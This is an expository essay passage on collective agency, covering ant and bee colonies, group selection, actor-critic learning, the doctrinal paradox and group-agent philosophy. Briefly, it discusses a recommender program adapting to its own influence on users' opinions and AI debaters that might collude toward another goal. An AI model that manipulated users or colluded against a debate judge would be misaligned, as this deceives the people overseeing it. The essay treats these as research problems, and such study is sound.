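Ants of the genus *Temnothorax*, which nest in small cavities such as rock crevices, choose homes in a similar way. Scouts lead nestmates to a site one at a time until enough ants are there, then carry the rest of the colony. A single ant can also choose a nest, so biologists can give one ant and a whole colony the same problem.

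*Emergence of Group Rationality from Irrational Individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) compared how single ants and whole colonies choose between nests. The ants like dark nests with small entrances. One nest was darker, and the other had a smaller entrance. The researchers then added a decoy nest that was clearly worse than one of the two but not the other. The decoy changed single ants' preferences between the original nests, which a fixed score for each nest can't explain, but it didn't change colonies' preferences. In a colony, most ants visit only one nest, so few of them make the comparison that misleads a lone ant.

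This division of labour also helps when there are many options. In *Groups Have a Larger Cognitive Capacity than Individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2012) offered single ants and whole colonies either two nests or eight, half of them good and half poor. Single ants made more mistakes with eight nests than with two, while colonies did about as well with either number.

Colonies can also choose less accurately than single ants. In *Ant Colonies Outperform Individuals when a Sensory Discrimination Task is Difficult but Not when It is Easy*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) varied the difference in quality between two nests. Colonies were better at telling similar nests apart, but single ants were more likely to choose correctly when the difference was large. In the researchers' model, both results come from recruitment. Recruitment combines many ants' uncertain judgments, which helps when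 the nests are similar. But if the first few scouts happen to favour the poor nest, their recruits bring more recruits, and the colony may commit to it before enough ants favour the better one. A lone ant that can easily see the difference isn't affected by this feedback.

A *Temnothorax* worker does not normally choose a home alone, so the experiments may understate how useful an ant's abilities are in her usual setting. They still show that a colony's preferences can be more consistent than its members'. For the decoy problem, a utility function describes the colony better than it describes the individual ant.

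### Ismael's objection: a swarm has no map

The philosopher Jenann Ismael attributes deliberation only to systems with more central organisation than a swarm has. In *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (2010), she argues that insect colonies are self-organising, meaning that their order arises from parts responding to local conditions, whereas people, armies and ships also govern themselves.

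Ismael's main example is a ship on which no crew member has an overall plan. The crew take readings and enter them on a map, which shows the ship's position and destination. Officers use the map to set a course, the crew adjust the sails and rudder, and the next readings show the result. The map is part of what she calls a self-representational loop, which combines information from all over the ship with stored knowledge and guides the whole vessel. In *On Being Some-One*, she adds that a self-governing system weighs the competing claims of its parts using a utility function that explicitly includes the good of the whole.

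Her distinction has practical consequences. A self-governing system can change its response to the same event when its plans or its beliefs about its position change, whereas a signal affects the parts of a self-organising system in a largely fixed way. A self-governing system also has a place where an outsider can intervene. A legislature that wants a chain of shops to stop selling bullets can order the head office to end the sales. But a beekeeper who knows that a hollow tree will be felled next week can't warn the swarm, and has to block the hole or remove the scouts that favour it.

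Even taken together, the swarm's waggle dances are not the kind of map Ismael requires of a self-governing system. Ismael allows a map to be "virtual and distributed", and the dances put discoveries from all directions into one code that any scout can read. But the system must also store the layout of the world separately from its own position, so that it can work out a new route after it moves. Each dance gives directions from the cluster, so if the beekeeper moved the cluster a kilometre, the old dances would point to the wrong places.

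Another reply is that insect colonies are flexible, though a fixed rule in each insect could produce the useful adjustments described here. Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues (2003), in *Speed Versus Accuracy in Collective Decision Making*, found that ant colonies in harsh conditions accept a smaller quorum, so they move sooner but make more mistakes. Bees likewise change the targets of their stop signals after a quorum. In a study of foraging, *Hive Minded* reports that stop signals helped the colony respond appropriately to a change in food quality, even though the bees sending them probably had no direct knowledge of the change.

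The likeness between bees and neurons doesn't settle the matter either. Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, compares minds to termite colonies and denies that there is a sharp line between systems that really have goals and systems that observers only describe as having them. Ismael replies that every complex system looks decentralised at a fine enough scale, so we can't infer how a whole person is organised from the fact that no neuron is in charge. A brain may choose between two patterns of dots much as a swarm chooses between trees, but it may also keep a model of itself and use it to plan next year. Nobody has found such a model in a swarm. The swarm's choice of a home counts as deliberation under Sourbut's scheme, but the swarm does not govern itself in Ismael's sense.

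### When a colony counts as one maximiser

A group can reach a single decision while its members have conflicting interests. To treat a colony as an agent with one goal, biologists need to know whether natural selection shapes its behaviour to serve the colony as a whole. Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, answer this with an equation devised by George Price:

Δp = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E[Cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)]

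Here Δp is the expected change in the frequency of a gene, p is the gene's frequency in colony i or in individual j of that colony, and w is reproductive success relative to the population average. The first term measures selection between colonies, and the second measures selection within them, averaged over all colonies.

Suppose a population consists of two colonies of two bees each. In one colony, a bee has a gene that makes her reproduce at her nestmate's expense, so her reproductive success is 1.2 and her nestmate's is 0.4. The bees in the other colony lack the gene, and each has a success of 1.2. Selection between colonies lowers the gene's frequency by 5 percentage points, because the colony that contains it does worse, but selection within colonies raises it by 10. The gene therefore spreads from 25 to 30 percent of the population, even though it harms the colony. A biologist who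 treated each colony as a single maximiser would predict that the gene would decline.

Gardner and Grafen require the second term to be zero, which happens if the members of each group are genetically identical or if none of them can expect to reproduce more than the others. They test each case against six links between selection and maximisation. One link is that if selection is changing nothing and no rare new gene could spread, every group must be doing as well as possible. All six links hold when members are identical. Only four hold when the group fully suppresses reproductive competition. The other two fail because a better arrangement might require several different genes that never happen to meet in one group. None of the links holds when members differ and can compete.

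Honeybee workers are not genetically identical, because their queen mates with many males. They also have a division of labour that the original model left out. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the model to colonies in which one queen reproduces and the workers are sterile. All six links hold in the extended model, whether the colony's behaviour is determined by the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both. Where the workers' genes have an influence, selection can improve that influence only if the queen is related to the workers, though a distant relationship is enough.

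The honeybee fails this test if one applies it strictly. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Twyman and Gardner find that all six links fail when workers reproduce this way, or when a colony has a second breeding queen. However, other workers eat most of these eggs, a behaviour called policing. *A Quantitative Study of Worker Reproduction in Honey Bee Colonies* (Visscher, 1989) estimates that only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. Gardner and Grafen accept such colonies as a good approximation to a single maximiser for most traits, just as biologists treat an animal as one despite the occasional gene that spreads at its expense.

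Nest choice is probably among the traits for which treating the colony as having one goal works best, because a poor cavity endangers the queen and all her workers. It works less well for the colony's ratio of males to females, since even sterile workers can have a genetic interest in a different ratio from the queen's. Policing is also hard to explain this way. Gardner and Grafen argue that policing helps give the colony a single goal, so it cannot have evolved to serve that goal. Workers may police because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to their half-sisters' sons.

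The condition is still open to dispute. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* distinguishes two ways of understanding the links between selection and maximisation, and the two have different implications. Even under Gardner and Grafen's own reading, a colony that meets the condition may choose badly. The condition identifies the goal that selection favours, but an ant colony can serve that goal and still follow its first few scouts into the worse of two nests.

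A colony can also lose its single goal. If a honeybee colony's queen dies and the workers fail to raise a replacement, many of them begin to lay eggs, and workers stop removing each other's eggs. The same bees then compete to leave sons before the colony dies out.

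## An actor and a critic that together pursue reward

A honeybee colony behaves most like a single agent when its members have nothing to gain by competing. One common kind of learning program combines an actor and a critic that have different goals. Together they behave like a single agent that pursues reward, a goal that neither part has.

These programs use actor-critic learning. The critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring. The actor learns to choose the action for which the critic predicts the most reward, without using the reward directly.

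### Following a change in reward through both parts

Suppose a program can go left for a reward of 1 or right for a reward of 3. With enough practice, the critic predicts 1 for left and 3 for right, so the actor goes right. The owner then raises the reward for left to 5. At first this has no effect, because the critic learns about left only when the program goes left. The actor therefore has to try each action at random now and then. Suppose the critic moves its prediction for an action halfway to the reward each time the program takes that action, like the rat's habit system with a learning speed of 0.5.

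| | Prediction for left | Prediction for right | Actor's choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Before the change | 1 | 3 | right |
| Left pays 5, before any try | 1 | 3 | right |
| After one try of left | 3 | 3 | either |
| After two tries | 4 | 3 | left |
| After three tries | 4.5 | 3 | left |

Neither part maximises reward. The critic's score depends only on its error:

W = −(R − Y)²

Here R is the reward and Y is the critic's prediction for the action taken. The critic scores 0 if it predicts 3 and the reward is 3, and also if it predicts 5 and the reward is 5, so it gains nothing from the larger reward. The actor's score is Y, so a mistaken prediction of 5 gives it the same score as a correct one. The pair still eventually chooses the action with the highest reward, as a single agent maximising reward would.

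This result depends on the random tries. If the actor never goes left, the critic keeps correctly predicting a reward of 3 for going right. Neither part can then improve its own score by changing alone, and the pair misses 2 units of reward at every step.

### An incentive that neither part seems to have

Now suppose that going left opens a gate, and that the payment of 5 lies behind it. An engineer may want to know in advance whether the program has an incentive to open the gate. One way to find out is to draw a causal game, a diagram of decisions, chance events and utilities in which arrows show direct influence. In the actor-critic pair, the actor chooses an action A, which changes the state S of the gate, which determines the reward R. The critic chooses its predictions Q. The arrows are:

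A → S → R → W

A → Y → W

Q → Y

Under the usual test, an agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that variable, to the agent's utility. The actor's utility is Y, and the path A → Y bypasses the gate. The critic's path, Q → Y → W, bypasses it too. So by this test neither part has an incentive to open the gate, although the pair will learn to open it.

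Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a version of this problem in 2019, using a diagram that treated only the critic as an agent. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues replied that the diagram should also have treated the actor as an agent, and that the test applies only to diagrams with one agent. They also drew a simpler diagram, A → S → R, in which a single agent chooses A and has R as its utility. In that diagram, the test does find an incentive to open the gate. They considered the simpler diagram accurate but less detailed. However, they didn't explain why it could stand in for the actor and critic, as Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond noted in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026).

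Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In one of their examples, a mouse starts between two squares, and the cheese is in the right-hand square 90 percent of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips into the other one. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time, and the mouse learns this over many trials, it will go left. But if the experimenter moves the cheese in only one trial, after the mouse has learned, the mouse has no chance to adapt.

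Kenton's group distinguish a mechanism, such as the rule for placing the cheese, from the variable it governs, such as the cheese's position in one trial. This distinction helps locate the actor-critic pair's missing incentive. Changing the mechanism that links actions to the gate changes the critic's predictions, which then change the actor's policy. The actor doesn't respond if someone holds the critic's predictions fixed. The influence runs through the critic's learning, which the ordinary diagram leaves out.

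This omission can make a product look safer than it is. Everitt and colleagues had proposed scoring a program that recommends content on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on actual clicks, so that the program would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, which will change the program's policy. The program then adapts to its own influence on people, even though the original diagram contains no path through their changed opinions.

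### Replacing two agents with one

Jørgensen and colleagues provide the missing argument by defining when one model can replace another. They start from the same division between variables and mechanisms. Mechanisms can depend on each other, as the actor's policy depends on the critic's predictions. A solution is a set of mechanisms that satisfies all these dependencies at once. When the mechanisms belong to agents, game theorists call a solution an equilibrium. A game can have several equilibria.

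Whether a mechanism counts as an agent depends on a utility function U and a standard of rationality. The standard lists the acceptable responses s in each context c, where a context is a setting of all the other mechanisms. Their main standard is best response, which accepts s if no alternative s′ has higher expected utility in that context:

E(U | s, c) ≥ E(U | s′, c) for every s′

A mechanism is an agent, relative to U and the standard, if its response is acceptable in every context. The actor meets this definition with Y as its utility, and the critic meets it with W.

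Without a further condition, everything would be an agent. If U gives every outcome the value 7, all responses are equally good, so even a rock maximises its expected utility. This description is compatible with any behaviour, so it predicts nothing. The paper therefore defines a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour, given the same inputs, differs between at least two contexts, which excludes the rock because it does the same thing in every context.

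This condition restricts the agent's behaviour but not its utility function. If U is 7 everywhere, a mechanism that changes its behaviour for no useful purpose still counts as a non-trivial agent. A claim that a group is an agent is therefore only as informative as the utility function attributed to the group.

To compare two models, the modeller matches each variable in the simple model to one or more variables in the detailed model, using each detailed variable at most once. A value mapping, τ, translates the variables' values. An intervention mapping, ω, translates changes in the mechanisms, though some changes may have no translation. For the actor-critic pair, the action, state and reward translate unchanged, and the critic's predictions and the two scores have no counterpart in the simple model.

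The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if the two models agree after every intervention y that has a translation:

P(τ(V)) in the detailed model after y = P(V*) in the simple model after ω(y)

V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the simple one. An experimenter gets the left side by intervening in the detailed system, letting its agents respond and translating the result. The experimenter gets the right side by translating the intervention first and then calculating the result from the simple model. The probabilities must match for every permitted intervention and when there is no intervention. If there are several equilibria, both models must give the same set of probability distributions.

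On this account, a group is a collective agent if a simple model that treats it as one agent passes the test. For a strong abstraction, every possible setting of the simple model's mechanisms must also be the translation of some intervention in the detailed system.

### Why the pair counts as a reward maximiser

The proof for the actor-critic pair uses two actions and two states, and the reward is either 1 or 0. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities that actions 0 and 1 lead to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. The expected rewards are:

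Action 0: s₀r₁ + (1 − s₀)r₀

Action 1: s₁r₁ + (1 − s₁)r₀

In the detailed model, the critic's predictions are these two sums, and the actor chooses the action with the larger one. In the simple model, a single agent compares the sums directly. Suppose s₀ = 0.2, s₁ = 0.9, r₀ = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.6. The expected rewards are 0.20 and 0.55, so both models predict action 1. If someone raises r₀ to 0.8, the expected rewards become 0.76 and 0.62, and both models predict action 0.

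Jørgensen and colleagues show in Proposition 17 that this agreement holds for every permitted intervention. They show that the simple model is a strong abstraction of the pair, and that its one agent makes best responses with the reward as its utility. The usual incentive test then applies to the simple model, where the path from action to reward does pass through the gate.

The proof assumes that the critic predicts the reward correctly for both actions. A perfect score doesn't guarantee correct predictions for both, because the score depends only on the prediction for the action taken. In the earlier example, a critic that wrongly predicts 1 for left has a perfect score as long as the actor keeps going right. A real program has to try both actions to learn what reward each one gives.

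### Two agents with the same goal

Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that two best-responding agents can share a utility without forming one best-responding agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both earn 1 if they both choose 0, both earn 2 if they both choose 1, and both earn nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing alone, and so is both choosing 1. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1.

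They find that the pair does pass the test under another standard, in which each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice. Both agents then choose 1. This works here because one combination is better than all the others. If both choosing 0 also gave a reward of 2, one agent could choose 0 and the other 1, each expecting the other to follow, and they would get no reward.

The algorithm that Kenton and colleagues use to find agents errs in the opposite direction. When they applied it to a game in which a human and a robot share a utility function, it assigned all the decisions to one agent. They counted this as a mistake and left the correction to later work.

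### When a group cannot be an agent

Proposition 16 gives three conditions under which a group is not a non-trivial agent. The simple model must be a strong abstraction of the detailed one, the members' mechanisms must be independent, meaning that each stays the same however the others change, and the value mapping must preserve every distinction among the inputs to the group's decision. If the members always respond to the same inputs in the same way, so does the group.

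We need the condition about inputs because a crude description can make a fixed rule look adaptive. The furnace thermostat from the wasteful house always runs the furnace below 72°F. Suppose a simple model records only whether the air is "cool", meaning below 75°F. The furnace might run for half of the cool readings in mild weather but nine-tenths in a cold spell, because more of them are below 72°F. The thermostat would then seem to have adapted, although its rule has not changed.

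The proposition also applies to some groups that look purposeful. A bee swarm deliberates in Sourbut's scheme. But if its scouts follow fixed rules and the model treats everything they detect as an input, the swarm's response to those inputs is fixed too, so it would not be a non-trivial agent.

Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about thermostats. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. They likewise count the process that trains a learning program as an agent, but usually not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts. For the bees, natural selection would take the place of the designers.

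Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like Proposition 16 could help with AI debate, a safety method in which programs argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters worked together toward another goal. Proposition 16 is only a first step because it doesn't cover debaters that adapt to each other.

### One step, settled behaviour and a chosen mapping

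Proposition 17 covers a program that acts only once. In a longer task, the reward that follows an early action depends on what the actor does later, so the correct predictions for the critic usually depend on the actor's policy, which in turn depends on the critic's predictions. A loop like this can have several solutions, whereas the one-step model has only one.

The models also describe equilibria but not the learning that leads to them. In the first example, a single agent that knew the new payment would go left immediately, but the pair keeps going right until the critic has learned enough. When several programs learn at once, their policies can cycle without ever settling.

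Another limit is that the modeller chooses the mapping. The basic definition of an abstraction lets a modeller leave every intervention without a translation, so that the models only have to agree about the undisturbed system. A strong abstraction rules this out for the simple model's own mechanisms, but the modeller still chooses those mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues let any further restrictions depend on the application. Exact agreement is also a demanding standard, and they accept approximate agreement in a simulation of voting countries.

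### Does the observer choose the unit?

If modellers choose the mapping, collective agency may seem to depend on them more than on the group. Burgess (2018), in *Spacetimes with Semantics (II)*, uses promise theory, a formal language in which independent agents make promises about their own behaviour. He argues that any observer can choose to treat a collection of agents as one entity, with or without promises from its members. The choice also depends on what the observer can detect. An outside observer can't see promises between the members, and one who registers only what two sources share can't tell them apart. For instance, a laboratory that measures only DNA would treat a letter and a blood sample from the same person as equivalent. Someone who saw only the actor-critic pair's actions and rewards would have little reason to divide it in two.

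In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to single agents. They start from a common view that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that an observer can judge each of these only after making some choice, and they call the set of choices a reference frame. A person's stick can fall inside or outside the person's boundary, depending on how the person is using it. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, which is the problem of constant utilities again. A fixed policy can count as adaptive because its output changes with its input, or as non-adaptive because its rule stays the same. The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a precise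 definition of frames and a formal proof to future work.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's internal states. Methods based on experiments also require prior choices. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may classify a variable as a decision, a utility or a chance event depending on which other variables the causal model includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that a modeller can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them.

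*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It instead divides systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, and reserves agency for the highest class.

But a property can depend on a frame and still be a matter of fact. A train passenger's speed differs relative to the carriage and to the track, but once you choose one of these, your measurement can be right or wrong. Similarly, in the test for collective agency, the modeller chooses the variables, mappings and standard of rationality, but not whether the two sides of the equation match. In the coordination example, they don't match under best response with the mapping used there. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive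 power could be one way to choose between frames, so their position is compatible with a test based on prediction.

Testing predictions can rule out some ways of dividing a system into agents, but more than one may remain. Under the proof's assumptions, the one-agent and two-agent models of the actor-critic pair both correctly predict the effects of changing the reward. An engineer who wants to know whether the program will learn to open the gate can use the simpler one-agent model, and could be misled by testing the parts separately. But if she freezes the critic's predictions at 1 and 3 and then raises the reward for going left to 5, she needs the two-agent model. It correctly predicts that the program will keep going right, while the one-agent model predicts that it will go left because it cannot represent the frozen critic.

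## Committees and voting countries

The actor and the critic together pursue a goal that neither has. Similarly, a committee's votes can commit it to a conclusion that most of its members reject, even when every member has reasoned correctly.

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. Judge 1 thinks both conditions are met, judge 2 thinks only the first is, and judge 3 thinks only the second is.

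| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in courts, where it became known as the doctrinal paradox. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002) show in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that it can affect any group that votes on connected questions.

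The trouble arises because different majorities accept the two premises. Among three judges, any two majorities share at least one judge, but they may share only one, and only a judge in both accepts the conclusion. With three premises, the majorities may have no member in common. List and Pettit imagine employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. If each of three employees doubts a different one of these premises, all three oppose the sacrifice, but every premise passes by two votes to one. A chairperson who took a show of hands on each premise and then applied logic would therefore commit them to giving up the pay rise.

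### One set of votes, three rulings

The court can make its record consistent by letting the majority settle any two of the questions and deducing the answer to the third.

| The majority settles | The court deduces |
|---|---|
| contract and breach | the defendant is liable |
| contract and liability | there was no breach |
| breach and liability | there was no valid contract |

Each repair overrules a different majority. The defendant loses under the first and wins under the other two. He may care which of those two the court uses, because a ruling that there was no contract could also free the other party from its obligations. Whoever decides which questions come first can therefore decide the case without changing anyone's vote.

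Legal doctrine requires a court to start with the premises. Pettit points out in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that most groups have no such rule, and that the problem can also develop gradually over separate votes. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers cutting other spending in September, those votes limit what it can consistently decide, even if its members had various reasons for them. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' views on every question or guarantee that its own views are consistent, but it can't be sure of doing both.

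### Why a better voting rule does not help

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider rules that turn members' judgments into a group judgment and meet three requirements. The rule must work for every combination of individually rational views (universal domain), give no member special weight (anonymity), and give two propositions the same answer if the same people support both (systematicity). No such rule always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed, meaning that the group answers every question, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from its answers.

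The case of the three judges shows why. Two judges accept the first premise, P, two accept the second, Q, and two accept the denial of "P and Q". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the court must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it has rejected the denial of "P and Q", so it must accept "P and Q", which implies P, a statement it has rejected.

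A group can still avoid this problem by giving something up. It can appoint one member whose views become the group's, as company directors sometimes do in effect, but this treats members unequally. It can also give some propositions priority, as the court does with its premises, but then members have to agree on which propositions are the premises, and what one member treats as a premise another often treats as a conclusion.

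A group can also require more than a simple majority. If there are k questions, a group that accepts an answer only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members support it will never contradict itself. Fewer than 1/k of the members disagree with each accepted answer, so even across all k questions, fewer than all of the members disagree with at least one. Somebody therefore agrees with every accepted answer, and since that person's views are consistent, the group's answers are too. But the group may leave some questions undecided. With three questions the threshold is two-thirds, which a court of three judges can exceed only by being unanimous, so it would decide nothing in the contract case.

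List found that majority voting avoids contradictions for an odd number of people if they can stand in a line such that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The person in the middle then belongs to every majority, so the group adopts that person's views. The three judges can't form such a line because each of them is alone on one question, so all three would have to stand at one of its two ends.

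### A view that belongs to the group

Pettit argues that a group with purposes of its own must resolve contradictions in its judgments, because it has to act on those judgments and answer for them. It must "collectivise reason", which means keeping the group's record consistent even when this overrules most of its members. He concludes that such groups are subjects with minds of their own, though he denies that they have any collective consciousness.

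A rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot in general be a function of its members' judgments on that proposition. In the contract case, the court's ruling on liability depends on how the judges voted about the contract and the breach. In *Group agency and supervenience* (2010), List and Pettit therefore call the dependence of the group's mind on its members "setwise", since the members' whole sets of judgments fix the group's whole set.

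*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) denies that these facts make it impossible to predict a group agent's views from its members' attitudes. The table of votes supports this objection. A clerk who knows all six votes on the premises, and knows that the court bases its ruling on the majority view of each premise, can work out that it will find the defendant liable without assuming a group mind. The clerk would get the ruling wrong only if they relied on the judges' views on liability alone.

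The group's past decisions still help predict its future ones. Suppose the court finds the defendant liable and all three judges then retire. A lawyer predicting how the court will treat a similar contract next year will learn more from the ruling than from interviewing the judges, two of whom disagreed with it. Whether this makes the court an agent depends on how "agent" is defined.

### Rovane: agents that people make

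The philosopher Carol Rovane thinks that agents come into being through effort. On her view, an agent exists wherever someone, or several people together, deliberate and act from a single point of view that aims at overall rational unity. Aiming at this unity means resolving contradictions, accepting the consequences of one's beliefs, ranking one's aims against each other and acting on the result. One person can also contain several separate efforts of this kind, so an agent need not correspond to exactly one human life.

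Suppose a woman runs a bakery by day and writes novels at night. Each pursuit has its own budget, plans and standards, and the aims of one never enter into deliberation about the other, so she never considers selling the bakery to pay for a year of writing. On Rovane's account, if this separation went deep enough, there would be two agents in one body.

To meet her standard, a committee would have to pursue consistency across its decisions and settle conflicts among its aims, so fixing one contradiction is not enough. A few scientists who ran a laboratory this way for years could meet the standard. While they deliberated for the laboratory, there might be only one agent at work, with no separate point of view for each scientist.

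Rovane disagrees here with List and Pettit, who accept group agents but hold that human beings are persons by nature, whatever groups they join. She thinks these two views are hard to hold together. If rational unity is what makes a group an agent, the same test should apply to a human being, who might fail it or might contain several agents that each pass it. Someone who thinks that a person's body or consciousness already makes them one agent will refuse to apply the same test to both, so the dispute depends on whether rational unity is the only test.

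### Korsgaard: one body has to do one thing

Christine Korsgaard agrees with Rovane that a person's unity is practical, but she gives a reason to expect one agent per body. People have to act, and each has only one body to act with. If the two hemispheres of someone's brain favoured different actions, the hemispheres would have to settle on one, because the body can't walk left and right at once. When people deliberate, they also have to regard themselves as something that exists over and above their competing desires and chooses among them. They need unity over time too, since most plans take longer than a moment, and someone who starts a medical degree relies on a later self to finish it.

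This argument applies to the baker, who at six in the morning can knead dough or sit at a desk but can't do both. Something has to settle which she does, but a fixed timetable could settle it, just as an arbitration rule settles whether a rat follows its habit or its plan. Having one body therefore limits her to one action at a time but doesn't require her to have a single ranking of aims. Korsgaard's point about longer plans is more demanding. If the bakery and the book each need all the baker's savings, a timetable doesn't help, and she has to compare the two.

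Some groups face a similar pressure. A court can issue only one ruling in a case, so its judges need a way to settle their differences. A reading club whose members disagree about a novel faces no such pressure, because nothing requires them to agree. Korsgaard's reason for unity therefore extends beyond the human body to anything whose parts share a single means of acting.

### Does acting together need a group agent?

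Michael Bratman explains shared action through the interlocking intentions of the people involved, without positing an additional agent. Suppose two friends paint a house together. In Bratman's account, each intends that they paint it, and intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. Each is also willing to fit their detailed plans together. If one is determined to paint the whole house red and the other to paint it all blue, they don't share an intention in this sense, although both intend that they paint the house. These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that each friend knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

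Kirk Ludwig reaches a similar conclusion from the grammar of sentences about groups. "The judges lifted the table" can mean that each judge lifted it separately, or that there was one lifting and each of the judges, and nobody else, was an agent of it. Neither reading requires the group to be an additional agent. "The court ruled" is harder to treat this way because a court outlasts its judges. Ludwig explains such sentences through the roles that individuals occupy and the rules they accept.

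Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, replies that some attitudes belong to a social agent and not to the individuals involved. He also rejects the idea that actions consist of bodily movements, which would imply that a group does nothing beyond what its members' bodies do. Another reply is that Bratman's friends are too simple a case. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) distinguishes acting jointly for one end from being organised to pursue shared goals flexibly across many situations. A group agent of the second kind can make and keep commitments because its members go along with an authorised spokesperson or a voice the group has constructed, but the friends could finish the house without any of this.

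The contract case supports part of this reply. Judges 2 and 3 both think the defendant is not liable, yet the court holds him liable, so the ruling can't be a belief that most of the judges share. But Bratman's supporters can answer that the judges share an intention to decide by the premises and stand by the result. That would explain why judge 2 signs a ruling she disagrees with. The discursive dilemma therefore doesn't settle whether interlocking intentions are enough to explain how a group's view can differ from its members' views.

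Philosophers still disagree about this. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account of group agency with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

### Five countries vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues leave aside what members have in mind and ask whether treating a group as one agent predicts its behaviour. In a simulation, they divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, the smallest with 99 citizens and the largest with 412. Each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was:

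U = aq − bq² − dQ²

Here q is the country's pollution and Q is the total for all five countries. Under the first two terms, the citizen gains from some pollution but loses from too much. The third term is the harm from the total. The numbers a, b and d differed between citizens. Jørgensen and colleagues then lowered a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium.

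In the simple model, each country is a single agent with a utility of the same form, but with its own numbers A, B and D. Setting the slope of this utility to zero gives the country's choice:

q = α/2 − δQ, where α = A/B and δ = D/B

A country with a larger α wants to pollute more, and one with a larger δ cuts back more as total pollution rises. Suppose there are two countries, each with α = 8 and δ = 0.5. Both choose a pollution level of 2, for a total of 4. If a campaign lowers the first country's α to 6, that country cuts its pollution to 1.25, but the second raises its own to 2.25 because the total has fallen. Predicting one country's pollution therefore requires accounting for the others'.

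To estimate δ for a country, the researchers changed preferences only in the other countries and observed how that country responded. They then trained a neural network to translate changes in citizens' preferences into values of α, using 1,000 sets of changes, and tested the predictions on another 500. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before the changes, or their average where the voting rule involved chance. The errors below are averages, summed across the five countries.

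| | Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline error | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error with countries as agents | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Change in error | −95.0% | −88.6% | +9.3% |

### What each voting rule does to the citizens' views

Imagine a country of three citizens whose ideal pollution levels are 2, 5 and 9, and ignore the other countries for the moment.

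Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their utility functions and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Payments remove the incentive to lie. In the usual version, anyone whose report changes the outcome pays an amount equal to everyone else's resulting loss. If the three citizens dislike departures from their ideals equally, the country chooses the average of those ideals, 5.33.

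This rule makes the country an exact utility maximiser. The citizens' functions add up to a function of the same form, in which A is the sum of the a's, and likewise for B and D. The simple model is therefore a perfect causal abstraction of the citizens, and the remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect learning. Jørgensen and colleagues call the rule unrealistic and use it as a simple check. The 95.0 percent reduction is therefore evidence that their fitting method works, but it adds little to what we know about groups.

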